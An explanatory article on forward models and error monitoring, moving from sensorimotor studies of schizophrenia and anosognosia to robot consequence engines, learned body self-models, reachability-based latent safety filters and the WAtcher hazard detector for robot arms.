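In 2005, Shergill and colleagues gave patients with schizophrenia the force-matching task, in which healthy people press too hard because self-applied force feels weak. The patients also pressed too hard, but by less, so they matched the force more accurately. *Schizophrenia and disordered sensorimotor control* (Joseph, Adams and colleagues, 2026) lists this reduced dampening of self-produced sensation among the abnormalities that may contribute to patients' movement problems.

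Medication could explain a difference between patients and healthy people, so Teufel and colleagues looked for the same pattern in people who took none. Twenty-eight healthy young adults did the force-matching task. As usual, they pressed too hard, and the excess grew with the target force. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about delusion-like ideas overshot less (r = −0.42, one-tailed p = 0.015), a correlation that accounts for about 18% of the variation in overshoot. A second questionnaire, on magical thinking, showed no significant relation. The result makes it less likely that drugs alone cause the patients' accuracy, but the sample was small.

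What force matching shows also depends on why self-touch feels weak, which is disputed. If the brain dampens all sensation during movement, as Brown and colleagues argue, then accurate force matching need not reveal anything about the quality of a forward model. *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (Adams, Stephan and colleagues, 2013) takes the same view, and argues that patients form predictions and register prediction errors normally but give sensory evidence too much weight. It compares this to a car with an oversensitive temperature light. A garage finds nothing wrong with the car, but the light keeps flashing. A driver who trusts the light will therefore sensibly start to doubt the garage, and then the guidebook that recommended it.

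Synofzik and colleagues (2010) studied the accuracy of prediction more directly. In the task, as Moore describes it, participants pointed with a hand they could not see while a white disc on a screen showed the movement rotated by some angle. They had to say which way the computer had rotated it. This requires an internal estimate of where the hand went that doesn't simply follow the disc. The patients relied more on the disc and less on internal signals than healthy people did.

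The theory behind this, cue integration, weights each source of information by its reliability, as the Kalman filter does. For a prediction and an observation of the same movement,

estimate = *w* × prediction + (1 − *w*) × observation

*w* = precision of prediction ÷ (precision of prediction + precision of observation)

where precision is one divided by the variance. Suppose that the hand goes straight ahead and the disc goes 20 degrees to the right. (The figures are invented.) If the prediction is four times as precise as vision, *w* is 0.8 and the person places the hand only 4 degrees to the right, so the rotation is easy to notice. If the prediction is a quarter as precise as vision, *w* falls to 0.2 and the estimate moves to 16 degrees. The person now believes that the hand went almost where the disc went, and has little reason to suspect the computer.

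Although people with this disorder may disown their own movements, that example implies that in many laboratory tasks they should claim movements that are not theirs, and they often do. *Agency in schizophrenia and autism*, a 2023 systematic review, found that the most common result, in 10 of 24 comparisons with healthy people, was that patients attributed too much to themselves. In one of the studies that Moore describes, participants watched a gloved hand on a screen and said whether it was their own or an experimenter's. When the experimenter made the same movement as the participant, patients, especially those with delusions of control, made more mistakes than healthy people.

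These results are hard to explain if patients simply lose the sense of having acted. Cue integration explains them better, because a person with poor internal predictions has to rely on outside cues and will claim or disown a movement depending on what those cues suggest. But this explanation can fit almost any result unless the experimenter measures the cues' reliability separately. *The experience of agency*, Synofzik's later account of the research, offers some further support. Two studies, one with distorted visual feedback and one that measured how people perceive the timing of an action and its effect, found signs of imprecise prediction, and in both studies the imprecision was associated with more severe symptoms. The same account advises caution about several earlier studies that linked the delusions to faulty prediction.

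It is hard to tell from behaviour whether a patient's predictions are imprecise or underweighted. Noisy predictions should get little weight, so a low weight is a fault only when the predictions are sound. Most of these tasks measure only the weight. *Sense of agency and its disturbances*, another systematic review from 2023, leaves open whether the problem lies in generating the prediction, in comparing it with sensation, or in both.

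The review by Joseph and colleagues describes evidence about prediction from eye movements, which doesn't involve touch or judging who acted. Patients' eyes lag behind a target that swings back and forth regularly, but they follow an irregular target as well as healthy people's eyes do. Prediction helps only with the regular target, so patients seem to have trouble using a prediction, not moving their eyes. Experiments that hide the target for part of its path have given less consistent results. The review also cites humanoid robots that moved in a disorganised way and held odd postures after their programmers reduced the precision of top-down signals. This shows that the mechanism can disrupt movement in a machine built to use it, but not that it does so in patients.

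The most serious doubt in the 2026 review is whether reduced dampening of self-produced sensation is specific to delusions of control. It also occurs in Parkinson's disease and in functional neurological disorder (symptoms such as weakness or tremor without the usual kind of neurological damage), and neither is known for these delusions. Imprecise or underweighted prediction may therefore contribute to the delusion, but something else has to turn an unexpected sensation into a belief about another person.

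### Anosognosia and the missing alarm

After a stroke that paralyses one side of the body, some patients insist that they can still move it. When asked to raise the paralysed arm, they may say they have raised it even though it hasn't moved. In *The neurological implications of metacognition*, Hulbig (2026) estimates that this happens in 10–18% of patients with weakness on one side soon after a stroke. The damage is usually in the right half of the brain and the paralysis on the left side of the body.

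This is easier to explain if the forward model still works. The patient intends to move, and the forward model predicts that the arm will move. The arm stays still, which should produce a large mismatch with the prediction. For some reason the patient doesn't notice the mismatch and is aware only of the predicted movement.

Fotopoulou and colleagues tested the role of intention in 2008 with a lifelike rubber hand placed where the patient's paralysed left hand would be. They compared four patients with anosognosia and four who were also paralysed but knew it. Sometimes the patient was to move the hand, sometimes the patient expected an experimenter to move it, and sometimes nobody was to move it. The patients with anosognosia were more likely to say that a motionless hand had moved if they had meant to move it themselves. General confusion or poor eyesight should have affected all three conditions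 alike, so neither is a likely explanation. Each group had only four patients, so the finding needs support from other methods.

That support comes from two-handed tasks. When healthy people draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines bulge into ovals. Garbarini and Pia (2013), in *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors*, report that the lines also became ovals when patients with anosognosia drew them with their healthy hand while trying to draw circles with their paralysed hand, which never moved. In a second study, such patients reached for a large, near target with the healthy hand while trying to reach for a small, distant one with the paralysed hand. The healthy hand slowed down, as it does in people who move both hands. Patients who knew they were paralysed showed neither effect.

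When the patients say they are moving, then, their brains appear to be preparing a real movement, and the preparation interferes with the healthy hand. Garbarini and Pia note that people who have lost an arm and can "move" a phantom one show similar ovals, yet they know that the arm is gone. A person can therefore have an active motor plan and still know the truth about the limb, so something else must also go wrong in anosognosia. The studies also leave out some patients, since not everyone with anosognosia has the illusion of movement.

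In *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error*, Preston and Newport (2014) discuss two reasons why people might fail to notice a mismatch between predicted and actual sensation. The comparison itself might be broken, or it might work while the threshold for awareness is far too high. Everyone needs some threshold, because one below the level of ordinary noise would make people doubt that their own movements were theirs.

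A patient known as GG provides the best evidence for a raised threshold. GG was unaware that his left side was paralysed, but he also failed to notice errors made with his healthy right arm. When experimenters shifted his view of that arm's movements by a large amount, he made crude corrections, including some large second movements, but never reported that anything was wrong. Some comparison must have been working for him to make these corrections. Awareness also commonly returns within a few weeks, which would be surprising if the stroke had destroyed the comparison mechanism.

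Preston and Newport then tried to raise the threshold in 22 healthy people. The participants reached for targets while seeing a cursor instead of their hand. In one training session of 80 reaches, the computer rotated the cursor's path by a random angle of up to 10 degrees in either direction. Because the rotations averaged zero, the participants had no consistent error to adapt to. In the other session, the cursor was accurate. After each session, they made 56 more reaches with rotations of 0, 4, 8 or 12 degrees and said whether they or the computer had controlled the cursor.

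After the noisy training, they said "self" on 68.7% of reaches, compared with 62.9% after the accurate training (p = 0.008). They had become more ready to accept the cursor's errors as their own, rather than clumsier, since their aim did not change significantly. The increase did not differ significantly between small and large rotations, as one would expect if the noise had moved a threshold. This would also fit people becoming more willing to say "self" without perceiving anything differently.

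A difference of six percentage points is much smaller than failing to notice a paralysed arm, so the experiment can only make the threshold theory plausible. A comparison in the paper's discussion may be more useful to anyone designing a monitor. Averaged over both sessions, participants accepted 86% of the 4-degree rotations as their own movements. In another study, which used only accurate feedback and 4-degree rotations, people accepted fewer than half. The two studies used different groups and laboratories, but the comparison suggests that people judge a mismatch against the range of errors they have recently experienced. If so, a period of noisy feedback would make a real fault harder to notice.

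One rival explanation of anosognosia is loss of sensation, since a patient who cannot feel the arm gets no signal that it is still. Another is neglect, a disorder of attention in which people ignore one side of space. A patient who never looks to the left won't see the motionless hand. *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues, 2020) compared 28 published cases of anosognosia with 35 stroke patients who had movement problems but were aware of them. Sensory loss was recorded for 14 of the 28 and 20 of the 35, so it was no more common in anosognosia. Neglect was much more common, recorded for 22 of the 28 and 12 of the 35. But because a third of the aware patients also had neglect, and some patients have anosognosia without it, neglect probably makes the mismatch easier to miss but isn't the whole cause. These counts are rough because the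 published reports often left out clinical details.

Monai and colleagues favour disconnection as the explanation. They found no brain region with more damage in patients with anosognosia than in the comparison group. But when they estimated which nerve pathways each stroke had cut, patients with anosognosia had lost more of the connections to the temporo-parietal junction, the insula and parts of the prefrontal cortex, regions that belong to networks for attention and other functions beyond movement. On this view, the motor system might detect the mismatch without the information reaching the systems that revise beliefs. The method was indirect, because the researchers traced the damage by hand from pictures in journals, often a few slices of the brain per patient. They also could not separate the effect of disconnection from that of neglect.

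Hulbig treats psychological denial as a possible contributor, because the paralysis may be too painful to accept. A wish to be well does not by itself explain why a healthy hand draws ovals, though it might help explain why a patient with an active motor plan holds on to it despite the evidence. Yet some patients are unaware of one disability while fully aware of another, which a general need to deny illness would not predict.

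### What people can notice for themselves

A biased model is the easiest fault to notice after the fact. People with ataxia can see the finger land on the cheek, and when they keep missing in the same direction, they can tell that the error is not chance. But they get no warning before the movement, because their only forecast comes from the biased model, which predicts that the finger will reach the nose. Watching more closely helps them correct a reach in progress, but it does not correct the model.

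Noise is harder to recognise, because one surprising sensation could have many causes. A person would have to repeat the same movement under the same conditions and look at the spread of the results. Patients with delusions of control do notice that something is wrong, but they place the cause outside themselves. They would need another source of information to find out that their own predictions are unreliable. Synofzik and colleagues found that these patients rely on outside cues, which can provide that check only when they are accurate; in the experiment, a computer had rotated them.

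If the threshold is too high, a person may notice nothing. GG did not know that his arm was making corrections, and he would have needed someone else to point them out. In anosognosia, even telling the patient often does not work. Monai and colleagues report that patients may blame an immobile arm on arthritis or a fall, or say that they do not feel like moving it just now. Outside evidence has to reach whatever controls the decision without depending on the faulty monitor to pass it on.

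These disorders are analogies for what might go wrong in a machine, not evidence of how robots fail. Strokes and psychoses affect many systems at once, and a safety filter has no awareness that could be impaired. Engineers can also record every prediction a robot makes and compare it with what happened, which neurologists can't do with a patient. But the arithmetic of bias, noise and threshold applies to any monitor that compares predictions with measurements. Averaging many predictions will reduce a robot's errors if they are mostly noise, but if they are mostly bias, the average will be just as wrong as a single prediction, and the close agreement among the predictions may make it look more trustworthy.

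## Robots that simulate their own bodies before acting

Engineers can write a robot's forward model, and the simulators they use to test robot software before it runs on real hardware already provide one. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, proposed putting such a simulator inside the robot so that the robot could simulate each possible action before acting. *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Winfield, 2014) calls this a consequence engine.

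The idea goes back at least to 1943, when Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later called animals that discard bad actions this way Popperian creatures, to distinguish them from Skinnerian creatures, which have to try an action and survive the result. Winfield presented the robot as an artificial Popperian creature. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) wrote that they knew of no earlier work that proposed such simulators for safety.

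### The consequence engine

Winfield compares the engine to a governor. It rules out bad actions and leaves the robot's ordinary controller to choose among the rest. It ran twice a second on e-pucks, small and simple mobile robots, and in each cycle it could simulate about 30 possible actions, each covering about 70 cm of motion. (The simulator was actually on a laptop that communicated with the robot over Wi-Fi.)

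In Blum and colleagues' version, a tracking system first supplies the position of every robot. For each candidate action, the simulator then plays forward the robot, its neighbours and the walls, including any bumps and swerves between them. A separate module checks whether another robot would come too close, and each action gets a score:

score = progress towards the goal − penalty if the simulated path is unsafe

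The robot takes the action with the highest score. The penalty is typically 100 times the largest progress score, so a safe action outranks an unsafe one. But if every action looks unsafe, they all carry the same penalty, and the robot takes the one that makes the most progress. So the engine blocks unsafe actions only when a safe one is available, and the design includes no separate fallback.

The robot predicts an action's outcome and judges it in separate steps, so engineers can change what counts as a bad outcome without changing the simulator. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) lists robots that used the same simulator to keep themselves safe, to protect other robots and to imitate one another's goals.

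The engine also needs a suitable limit on how far ahead it simulates. If the limit is too short, the robot has no time to get out of the way. If it is too long, almost every simulated action eventually leads to a dangerous encounter, leaving the robot with no good option. Blum and colleagues varied the simulated time between 7.5 and 15 seconds, shortening it when an action looked dangerous and lengthening it when the action looked safe.

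### The corridor experiment

Blum and colleagues tested the engine in a corridor 2.2 metres long and one metre wide. One e-puck had to get from one end to the other while five others wandered around, representing people absorbed in their phones. The researchers counted the robot as "in danger" whenever another robot came within 22 cm. For comparison, a robot without the engine made the same trip from the same starting positions. It drove straight for the far end and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away. The researchers ran each version 54 times with real robots and 88 times in simulation.

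Winfield's Robohub summary, *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018), reports that the engine cut the share of time the robot spent in danger from about 20% to a mean of zero. The paper claims slightly less, describing the robot as almost perfectly safe in simulation and much safer than before in the real corridor. The robot took about 50% longer and travelled about 30% farther, because it made detours and sometimes stopped to wait.

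The experiment shows that lookahead can work when the predictions are good. The predictions here were nearly ideal because the simulator contained the same simple program that the wandering robots ran. An overhead motion-capture system also gave the engine every robot's position with almost no noise, while the comparison robot could sense only what was right next to it. Some of the improvement may come from better sensing rather than from prediction. The comparison robot also wasn't programmed to stay 22 cm away from the others, and its simple reflexes did prevent collisions.

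Even in these conditions, the simulated paths drifted away from the real ones. Blum and colleagues think most of the drift came from the motion-capture system, whose coordinates were about 3 degrees out of line with the arena, and much less from the simulator. The engine limited the drift by discarding its forecasts every half second and starting again from fresh measurements.

### Assumptions in plain view

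Because people write this kind of simulator, they can find some of its mistakes by reading it. Blum and colleagues' simulator does not account for other robots that also plan ahead, so they could foresee that two robots with consequence engines might meet head-on and keep dodging back and forth, like pedestrians on a pavement. They expected random noise to break the deadlock. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) also points out that the engine relies on simplifying assumptions about how people and other robots move and where they are going.

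Engineers can also test the rules a robot uses to choose an action. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) does this for an engine meant to protect people as well as the robot. In earlier trials, an e-puck had moved into the path of other e-pucks, again standing in for people, so that they would turn aside before driving into a hole. It kept a single "person" out of the hole in every run. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

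The proposed rule scores each outcome 0 if the person is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If all the robot's actions leave the person equally safe, the robot picks one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action with the lowest score for the person, even if that means colliding with them.

Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine so that they could examine it with a model checker, a program that works through every possible run of another program. They proved that a person never fell into the hole if the robot had registered the danger and had a safe path to that person. They could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person.

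The proof applies to a grid of 25 squares, where the simulator predicts that anyone standing next to the hole will fall, though a real person might stop at the edge. Someone who objects to that assumption can find and change the line of code that sets it, but a proof about the grid cannot show that the grid resembles a real room.

### Learning the shape of a body

A hand-written simulator becomes inaccurate when the robot's body changes, such as when a motor fails or a leg breaks. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that could work out its own structure. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted. A computer generated 15 possible body structures that could explain the tilt, then searched for the next movement for which their predicted tilts differed most. The robot made that movement, the computer revised the candidates, and the cycle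 continued for 16 movements. The computer could then use the best candidate as a simulator to work out how the robot should walk.

This method found the right arrangement of body parts in 13 of 30 attempts, compared with 7 or 8 when the movements were random. After the lower part of one leg came off, it estimated the length of what remained to within about 2 cm on average, and the robot found a new way to walk. The damage test was easier in one respect because the search began from a correct model of the intact body and changed only the limb lengths.

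The robot could not check its best model against its true shape, but the computer could measure how much the candidate models disagreed. Across the 30 attempts, this disagreement correlated moderately with the best model's error (rank correlation of 0.425). Agreement among the candidates was therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the best model was right.

Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, tried a version of the method on a six-legged robot. It found no working gait for any of the three kinds of damage they tested. Sometimes the model had the wrong shape. In other cases, a gait worked in the model but failed on the floor, sometimes making the robot fall over or walk backwards. Koos and colleagues think the 2006 robot had a milder form of the same problem, because its model could not fully capture slipping and friction.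 They ran each test only five times and were promoting a rival method, but simulated and real walking often differ in robotics.

Their own method keeps the model of the undamaged robot and learns which gaits match the model's predictions, so the robot can avoid the others. It found much faster gaits in about 20 minutes, after 25 trial walks. But a robot can only learn which predictions to distrust by acting on some of them. When the robot had lost a hind leg, about half of the trial walks tipped it over.

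### Seeing the whole arm

The 2006 robot represented its body as a few connected limbs. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, trained a neural network to represent the full surface of a robot arm. Five depth cameras recorded the arm in 7,888 random poses. The network learned a function

*d* = *F*(point in space, joint angles)

where *d* is the distance from that point to the surface of the arm, and is zero if the point lies on the surface. A planner can therefore find out whether any part of the arm would touch a given spot if the joints moved to given angles. The model was accurate to about 1% of the arm's workspace.

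Chen and colleagues tested collision checking in simulation by asking the planner for 100 paths around a block. It returned 95 that the self-model had classed as collision-free. The arm completed 92 safely and hit the block on the other three. An error rate of about 3% among approved paths is good for a model that learned the arm's shape from random movements, but it is high for a robot that works beside people and makes thousands of movements a day.

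The self-model can also reveal damage. Chen and colleagues compared its prediction with the arm's current shape, and then with the arm's earlier shape at the same joint angles. A much larger error for the current shape meant that the body had changed. To find out how, they searched for the joint angles that best explained the camera images. When they disconnected a motor, the search kept returning about 90 degrees for that joint, whatever the command, which identified the fault. When they attached a plastic stick to the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the shape itself must have changed. The model then relearned the body from 50 new examples in about eight minutes. To make the diagnosis, the researchers assumed that only one of these two kinds of change had happened.

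*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. A network learned the three-dimensional shape of a four-jointed arm from its silhouette in 10,000 images. The researchers then replaced one link with a bent one to imitate damage from an overload. The predicted silhouette no longer matched the camera image, but after the network was retrained on new images, the two matched again.

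A robot cannot tell from such a mismatch alone whether the fault lies in its body or in the camera image. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blur and image noise sharply reduced the accuracy of Hu and colleagues' method. That method separates the arm from the background by colour, which failed in cluttered, colourful scenes. Cleaning up the images and using a better way to pick out the robot restored most of the accuracy. Without such precautions, a robot could mistake a dirty lens for a bent arm, and retraining on those images might replace a correct self-model with a wrong one.

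A robot may also have to identify its own body. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a humanoid that does this by finding which of several bodies moves in response to its commands. It then builds a three-dimensional model of that body, which it can check and update later.

### Adapting within seconds

Eight minutes is a long time for a damaged robot to wait. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, cut this to 37 seconds for a single soft actuator, a flexible plastic lattice that lengthens when a motor twists it. Its self-model predicts the forces on the actuator from its measured position. Before any new damage occurs, the method prepares 30 versions of the prediction, each for a different state of damage. Afterwards it fits a weighted sum:

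predicted force = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*₃₀*f*₃₀

Each *f* is one version's prediction, and the weights *a* are the only numbers the robot has to learn. Learning them takes 30 seconds of measurements and seven seconds of computing. Across cuts at different places, the average squared error in sensing force fell by 87%.

Avtges and colleagues also built a wrist from six of these actuators and mounted it on a robot arm, which used the wrist's force sensing to slide along a curved surface. The undamaged wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path. After the researchers burned one actuator and cut another, the wrist failed before the end of the path. Once the self-model had adapted, the wrist again stayed in contact for 85% of the path, averaged over three trials.

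The speed depends on about six hours of recordings that the researchers first collected from intact and deliberately damaged actuators. The fitting step also needs a force sensor or a known weight to provide the true force values. Unlike Chen and colleagues' self-model, this one estimates the current force on the wrist and does not check where a proposed movement would lead.

### Where a body model stops

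A model of the body's shape could prevent some of the accidents in the cupboard example, but it contains little information about the mug or the bowls.

| Possible accident | Can a model of the body's shape predict it? |
|---|---|
| The elbow hits the shelf | Yes, if the robot also has the shelf's position |
| The forearm hits the robot's own base | In principle, by comparing the predicted positions of the two parts |
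| A bent arm swings lower than it used to | Yes, once the model has relearned the arm |
| The mug slips out of the fingers | No, because that depends on grip and friction |
| The mug drags the bowls off the shelf | No, because the model does not represent how objects push one another |
| A person reaches into the cupboard | No, because the model covers only the robot |

Hu and colleagues assume that the robot has the position and size of every obstacle beforehand. Held objects add another difficulty, because a robot that picks up a mug has in effect changed shape. *Know Your Body* (2026) addresses part of this problem by storing lasting facts about the body separately from temporary ones. When the robot changes its grip on a tool, it discards its estimate of how the tool is attached but keeps its model of the fingers. Such a model still would not predict that an open bag of sweets is about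 to spill.

Engineers could add more of the scene to a hand-built simulator, as Blum and colleagues did with the walls and the other robots. That was practical because a few rules describe how an e-puck moves. To simulate the bag of sweets, someone would have to specify how the plastic folds, how the sweets slide over one another and how full the bag is, and then do the same for the next object. People are even harder to simulate. In 2018, Blum and colleagues judged that learned models could not yet match their simulator's detail and precision, but they considered it necessary to eventually replace the simulator with learned models of the surroundings and other agents. Researchers attempt this with learned world models, which use recordings of what happened when robots acted to predict the whole scene.

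Moving from explicit rules to learned models makes mistakes harder to find by inspection. Dennis and colleagues could point to the rule used to predict when a person would fall. Chen and colleagues' network contains no such rule, but they could draw the arm as the network represented it and see where the drawing differed from the real arm. Some world models produce video that an engineer can watch, but the video does not show the model's assumptions about friction or the weight of the bag, which engineers have to infer by testing its predictions.

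## The case for checking actions in a learned world model

People can tell from a photograph whether sweets have spilled without knowing the physics of the bag, so they can define a failure by labelling some of the images in a robot's recordings. This makes learned world models attractive for safety. The robot must still go beyond recognising a spill and stop the movement that causes it early enough to help.

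### When failure becomes unavoidable

Nakamura and colleagues do this with a latent safety filter. A classifier gives each latent state of the world model a positive number if the scene is safe and a negative one if a failure has happened. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, then identifies which of the states scored as safe will lead to failure whatever the robot does. If the policy's next action would take the robot too close to one of those states, the filter overrides the action.

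Engineers had mostly used reachability analysis for avoiding collisions, where they could write the equations of motion by hand. It gives every state a value:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

Here z is the current latent state, a is an action the robot could take, and z′ is the state that the world model predicts will follow. ℓ(z) is the classifier's number for the current state. The "max" assumes that the robot takes the best action available. The "min" keeps the worst moment along the way, so that a tidy scene later on cannot cancel out a spill. V(z) is therefore the lowest point the robot will pass through if it does its best from now on. If V(z) is negative, the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. (Some world models predict a range of possible next states, and the equation then uses the average of V over them.)

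An invented version of the bag problem has only three states:

| State | ℓ | Where the actions lead | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Held**: the arm grips the closed end of the bag, with the sweets inside | +1 | Holding still leads back to Held, and yanking leads to Yanked | min{+1, max(+1, −1)} = +1 |
| **Yanked**: the bag is moving up fast, with the sweets still inside | +1 | Slowing down and tilting both lead to Spilled | min{+1, max(−1, −1)} = −1 |
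| **Spilled**: the sweets are on the table | −1 | Every action leads back to Spilled | −1 |

The values are easiest to work out backwards. No action puts the sweets back, so Spilled has a value of −1. Both actions from Yanked lead to Spilled, so Yanked also has a value of −1, although the classifier still rates it as safe. Held has a value of +1 because the robot can stay there. A filter that uses V therefore blocks the yank, whereas one that used only the classifier would allow it because no sweets have spilled in the state that follows.

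There is a small gap in this calculation. Holding still leads from Held back to Held, so the equation defines V(Held) partly in terms of itself, and any value from −1 to +1 would satisfy it. Nakamura and colleagues close the gap with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

With γ = 0.9, the only solution is +1 for Held, −0.8 for Yanked and −1 for Spilled. The drawback is that distant failures look milder. If the spill were inevitable but seven steps away, V would be about +0.04, just on the safe side of zero. On the real arm, though, the filter took over when V for the predicted next state fell to 0.3 or below. The researchers chose this margin to allow for numerical errors and delays. The filter then used an action from a safety policy trained to keep V as high as possible.

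A real latent state contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, so nobody can fill in the table by hand. Nakamura and colleagues trained a network to approximate V by trial and error inside the world model, so the robot didn't have to spill any more sweets during training. In their first experiment, each practice run started from a recorded image and lasted only 25 steps, because the predictions would otherwise have drifted too far from anything in the recordings.

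### From a simulated car to a real bag

That first experiment involved a simulated car steering around an obstacle, a problem simple enough for the researchers to calculate the correct V. The filter, which worked from camera images and the car's heading, did almost as well as one given the car's exact position. It misclassified 2.4% of states, compared with 1.9% for the other filter. From 250 starting points where escape was possible, the image-based filter avoided the obstacle in 240 cases and the other in 246.

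Gaps in the training data mattered more. When the researchers trained the world model only on recordings of the car going straight or turning left, the filter classified states as unsafe if the car needed to turn right to escape. Here the gap made the filter too cautious, but a model whose training data lacks a danger could just as easily fail to predict it.

A second simulation was closer to the cupboard problem. An arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it could touch and tilt but not knock over. In one recorded sequence, the red blocks began to tip at step 14 and had fallen by step 28. V turned negative as soon as they began to tip, whereas the classifier reacted only once they had fallen. Over 50 starting positions, a red block fell in 20% of runs with the filter and 36% without it, and the filter raised the share of safe lifts from 64% to 80%. Training had already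 penalized the base policy for toppling blocks. An alternative filter, which blocked actions whose estimated risk of failure exceeded a strict limit, let blocks fall in 22% of runs but left the task unfinished in 70%.

For the bag of Skittles, the world model learned from 1,300 recordings of a real arm: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of lifts without a spill, and 150 of lifts that spilled. To get a policy prone to spilling, the researchers sealed a bag's opening from the inside and demonstrated lifting it by the closed end. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and in three of those it lost a single sweet. A better policy, trained on careful lifts, lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

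The filter also made distinctions that a simple speed limit or a ban on certain grips would not. When a person steering the arm remotely pulled the bag up sharply by its closed end, the filter stopped the pull. When they moved the bag from side to side with the same grip, the filter only slowed the movement, and when they lifted the bag by its open end, it did not intervene.

Fifteen runs is a small sample, and a spill in about a quarter of them would be unacceptable in a more dangerous task. The filter also worked better with new colours than with new physical properties. It prevented the spill each time the researchers replayed a lift known to cause one, using Skittles bags of other colours and then a black tablecloth. M&M's have different weights and come in stiffer bags, and the filter failed with two of the three kinds tested. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that it can protect only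 against outcomes the world model can predict, which is why the training data has to include some failures. Later filters add an estimate of the world model's uncertainty.

### Refusing fewer safe actions

A filter that blocked every action would prevent every spill, so a filter must also be judged by how often it blocks harmless actions. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compared three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball towards a goal. A block stood in a different place in each episode, and an action counted as hazardous if the ball touched the block or a wall.

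Conformal calibration made the comparison fair by setting each filter's threshold from its scores on unsafe actions that it did not train on. If new unsafe actions come from the same distribution, the probability that the filter lets one through is at most a chosen value, here 2%. All three filters missed about 2% of unsafe actions, so the remaining difference was in how many safe actions they refused.

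| What the filter works from | Safe actions refused | Goals reached with the planner |
|---|---|---|
| The world model's latent state | 30% | 39% |
| The latent state of a world model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 16% | 72% |

Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but the ball hit a wall in 37% of episodes and the block in 11%. With the separate encoder, those figures fell to 6% and 1%.

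The filter on the world model's latent state did badly because that state left out the block. Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so the same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. Although the block was visible in the images, this filter treated both scenes the same in every pair, rejecting the push in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. The filter with the separate encoder got both scenes right in 86% of pairs.

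This result comes from one simulated maze, and the calibration used random pushes, which may differ from the ones a planner chooses. The best-performing design also classifies an image and an action directly, without predicting the next latent state. The result is good evidence that a learned check can prevent accidents while still letting a robot act, but weaker evidence that the check needs a world model's predictions.

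### WAtcher: using the policy's own predictions

World-action models already generate video of what should follow their actions, but most of them carry out the actions whatever the video contains. Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, added a check between the two. Their system works in a loop:

1. The policy proposes an action chunk of 16 commands, about a second of movement.
2. The video component of the same network holds those commands fixed and generates a low-resolution image of the expected outcome for each camera.
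3. A separate network called Safe-Guard takes in the current images, the imagined ones, the robot's state and all 16 commands. It gives a risk score to each command and to the chunk as a whole, and the highest score counts.
4. If that score is below a threshold, the robot carries out the chunk, or the first half of it on the real arm. Otherwise it retreats in small steps, takes new images and lets the policy propose again. In simulation, three rejections in a row bring the robot to a stop.

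WAtcher trains its network to predict the result of a given action, which a network trained only to generate actions and video together may be unable to do. Networks of this kind learn to turn random noise into actions and video. Shan and colleagues added noise to the two separately, so the network also learned to produce the video when the actions were already fixed. The policy's video component can therefore serve as a forward model with little extra computation. The policy has about a billion parameters and takes 92 ms per decision. Safe-Guard has 1.7 million parameters, and the check adds 32 ms.

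The whole chunk gets a score because some hazards don't show up in any single command. For example, an object may slip gradually over the full second, or a push may move it off its support only when combined with later commands.

Safe-Guard also needed examples of accidents, which are rare in ordinary demonstrations. Shan and colleagues built an automated pipeline that altered expert movements from two simulators and a real UR7e arm by aiming the gripper into the table, loosening the grip during transport, or moving a knife towards a person's hand. The robot carried out each altered movement, and the pipeline labelled it by what happened. Unintended contact, dropped objects and a knife touching a hand counted as hazards, but failing at the task alone did not. This produced 25,434 labelled windows, 7,392 of them hazardous. Two people checked 300 random windows without knowing the pipeline's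 labels and agreed with 95.7% of those labels.

### How well Safe-Guard works

The main test used 1,352 new windows. Shan and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hazards a detector catches and the share of safe actions it lets through. Guessing would score 50% on this measure.

| Detector | New windows | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-Guard | 92.1% | 75.9% |
| Vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same data | 89.4% | 73.7% |
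| Monitor modelled on ContactGuard, which uses a separate world model | 87.9% | 70.8% |
| Collision check with exact geometry | 72.2% | not tested |

On a separate set of 300 questions, Safe-Guard averaged 94.2%, while the best of ten general-purpose AI models scored 73.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.5%. The general-purpose models were given no training examples or imagined images, so the comparison mostly shows that general knowledge is a poor substitute for data on accidents. With richer inputs and one example of each kind of hazard, the best of them reached 81.0%.

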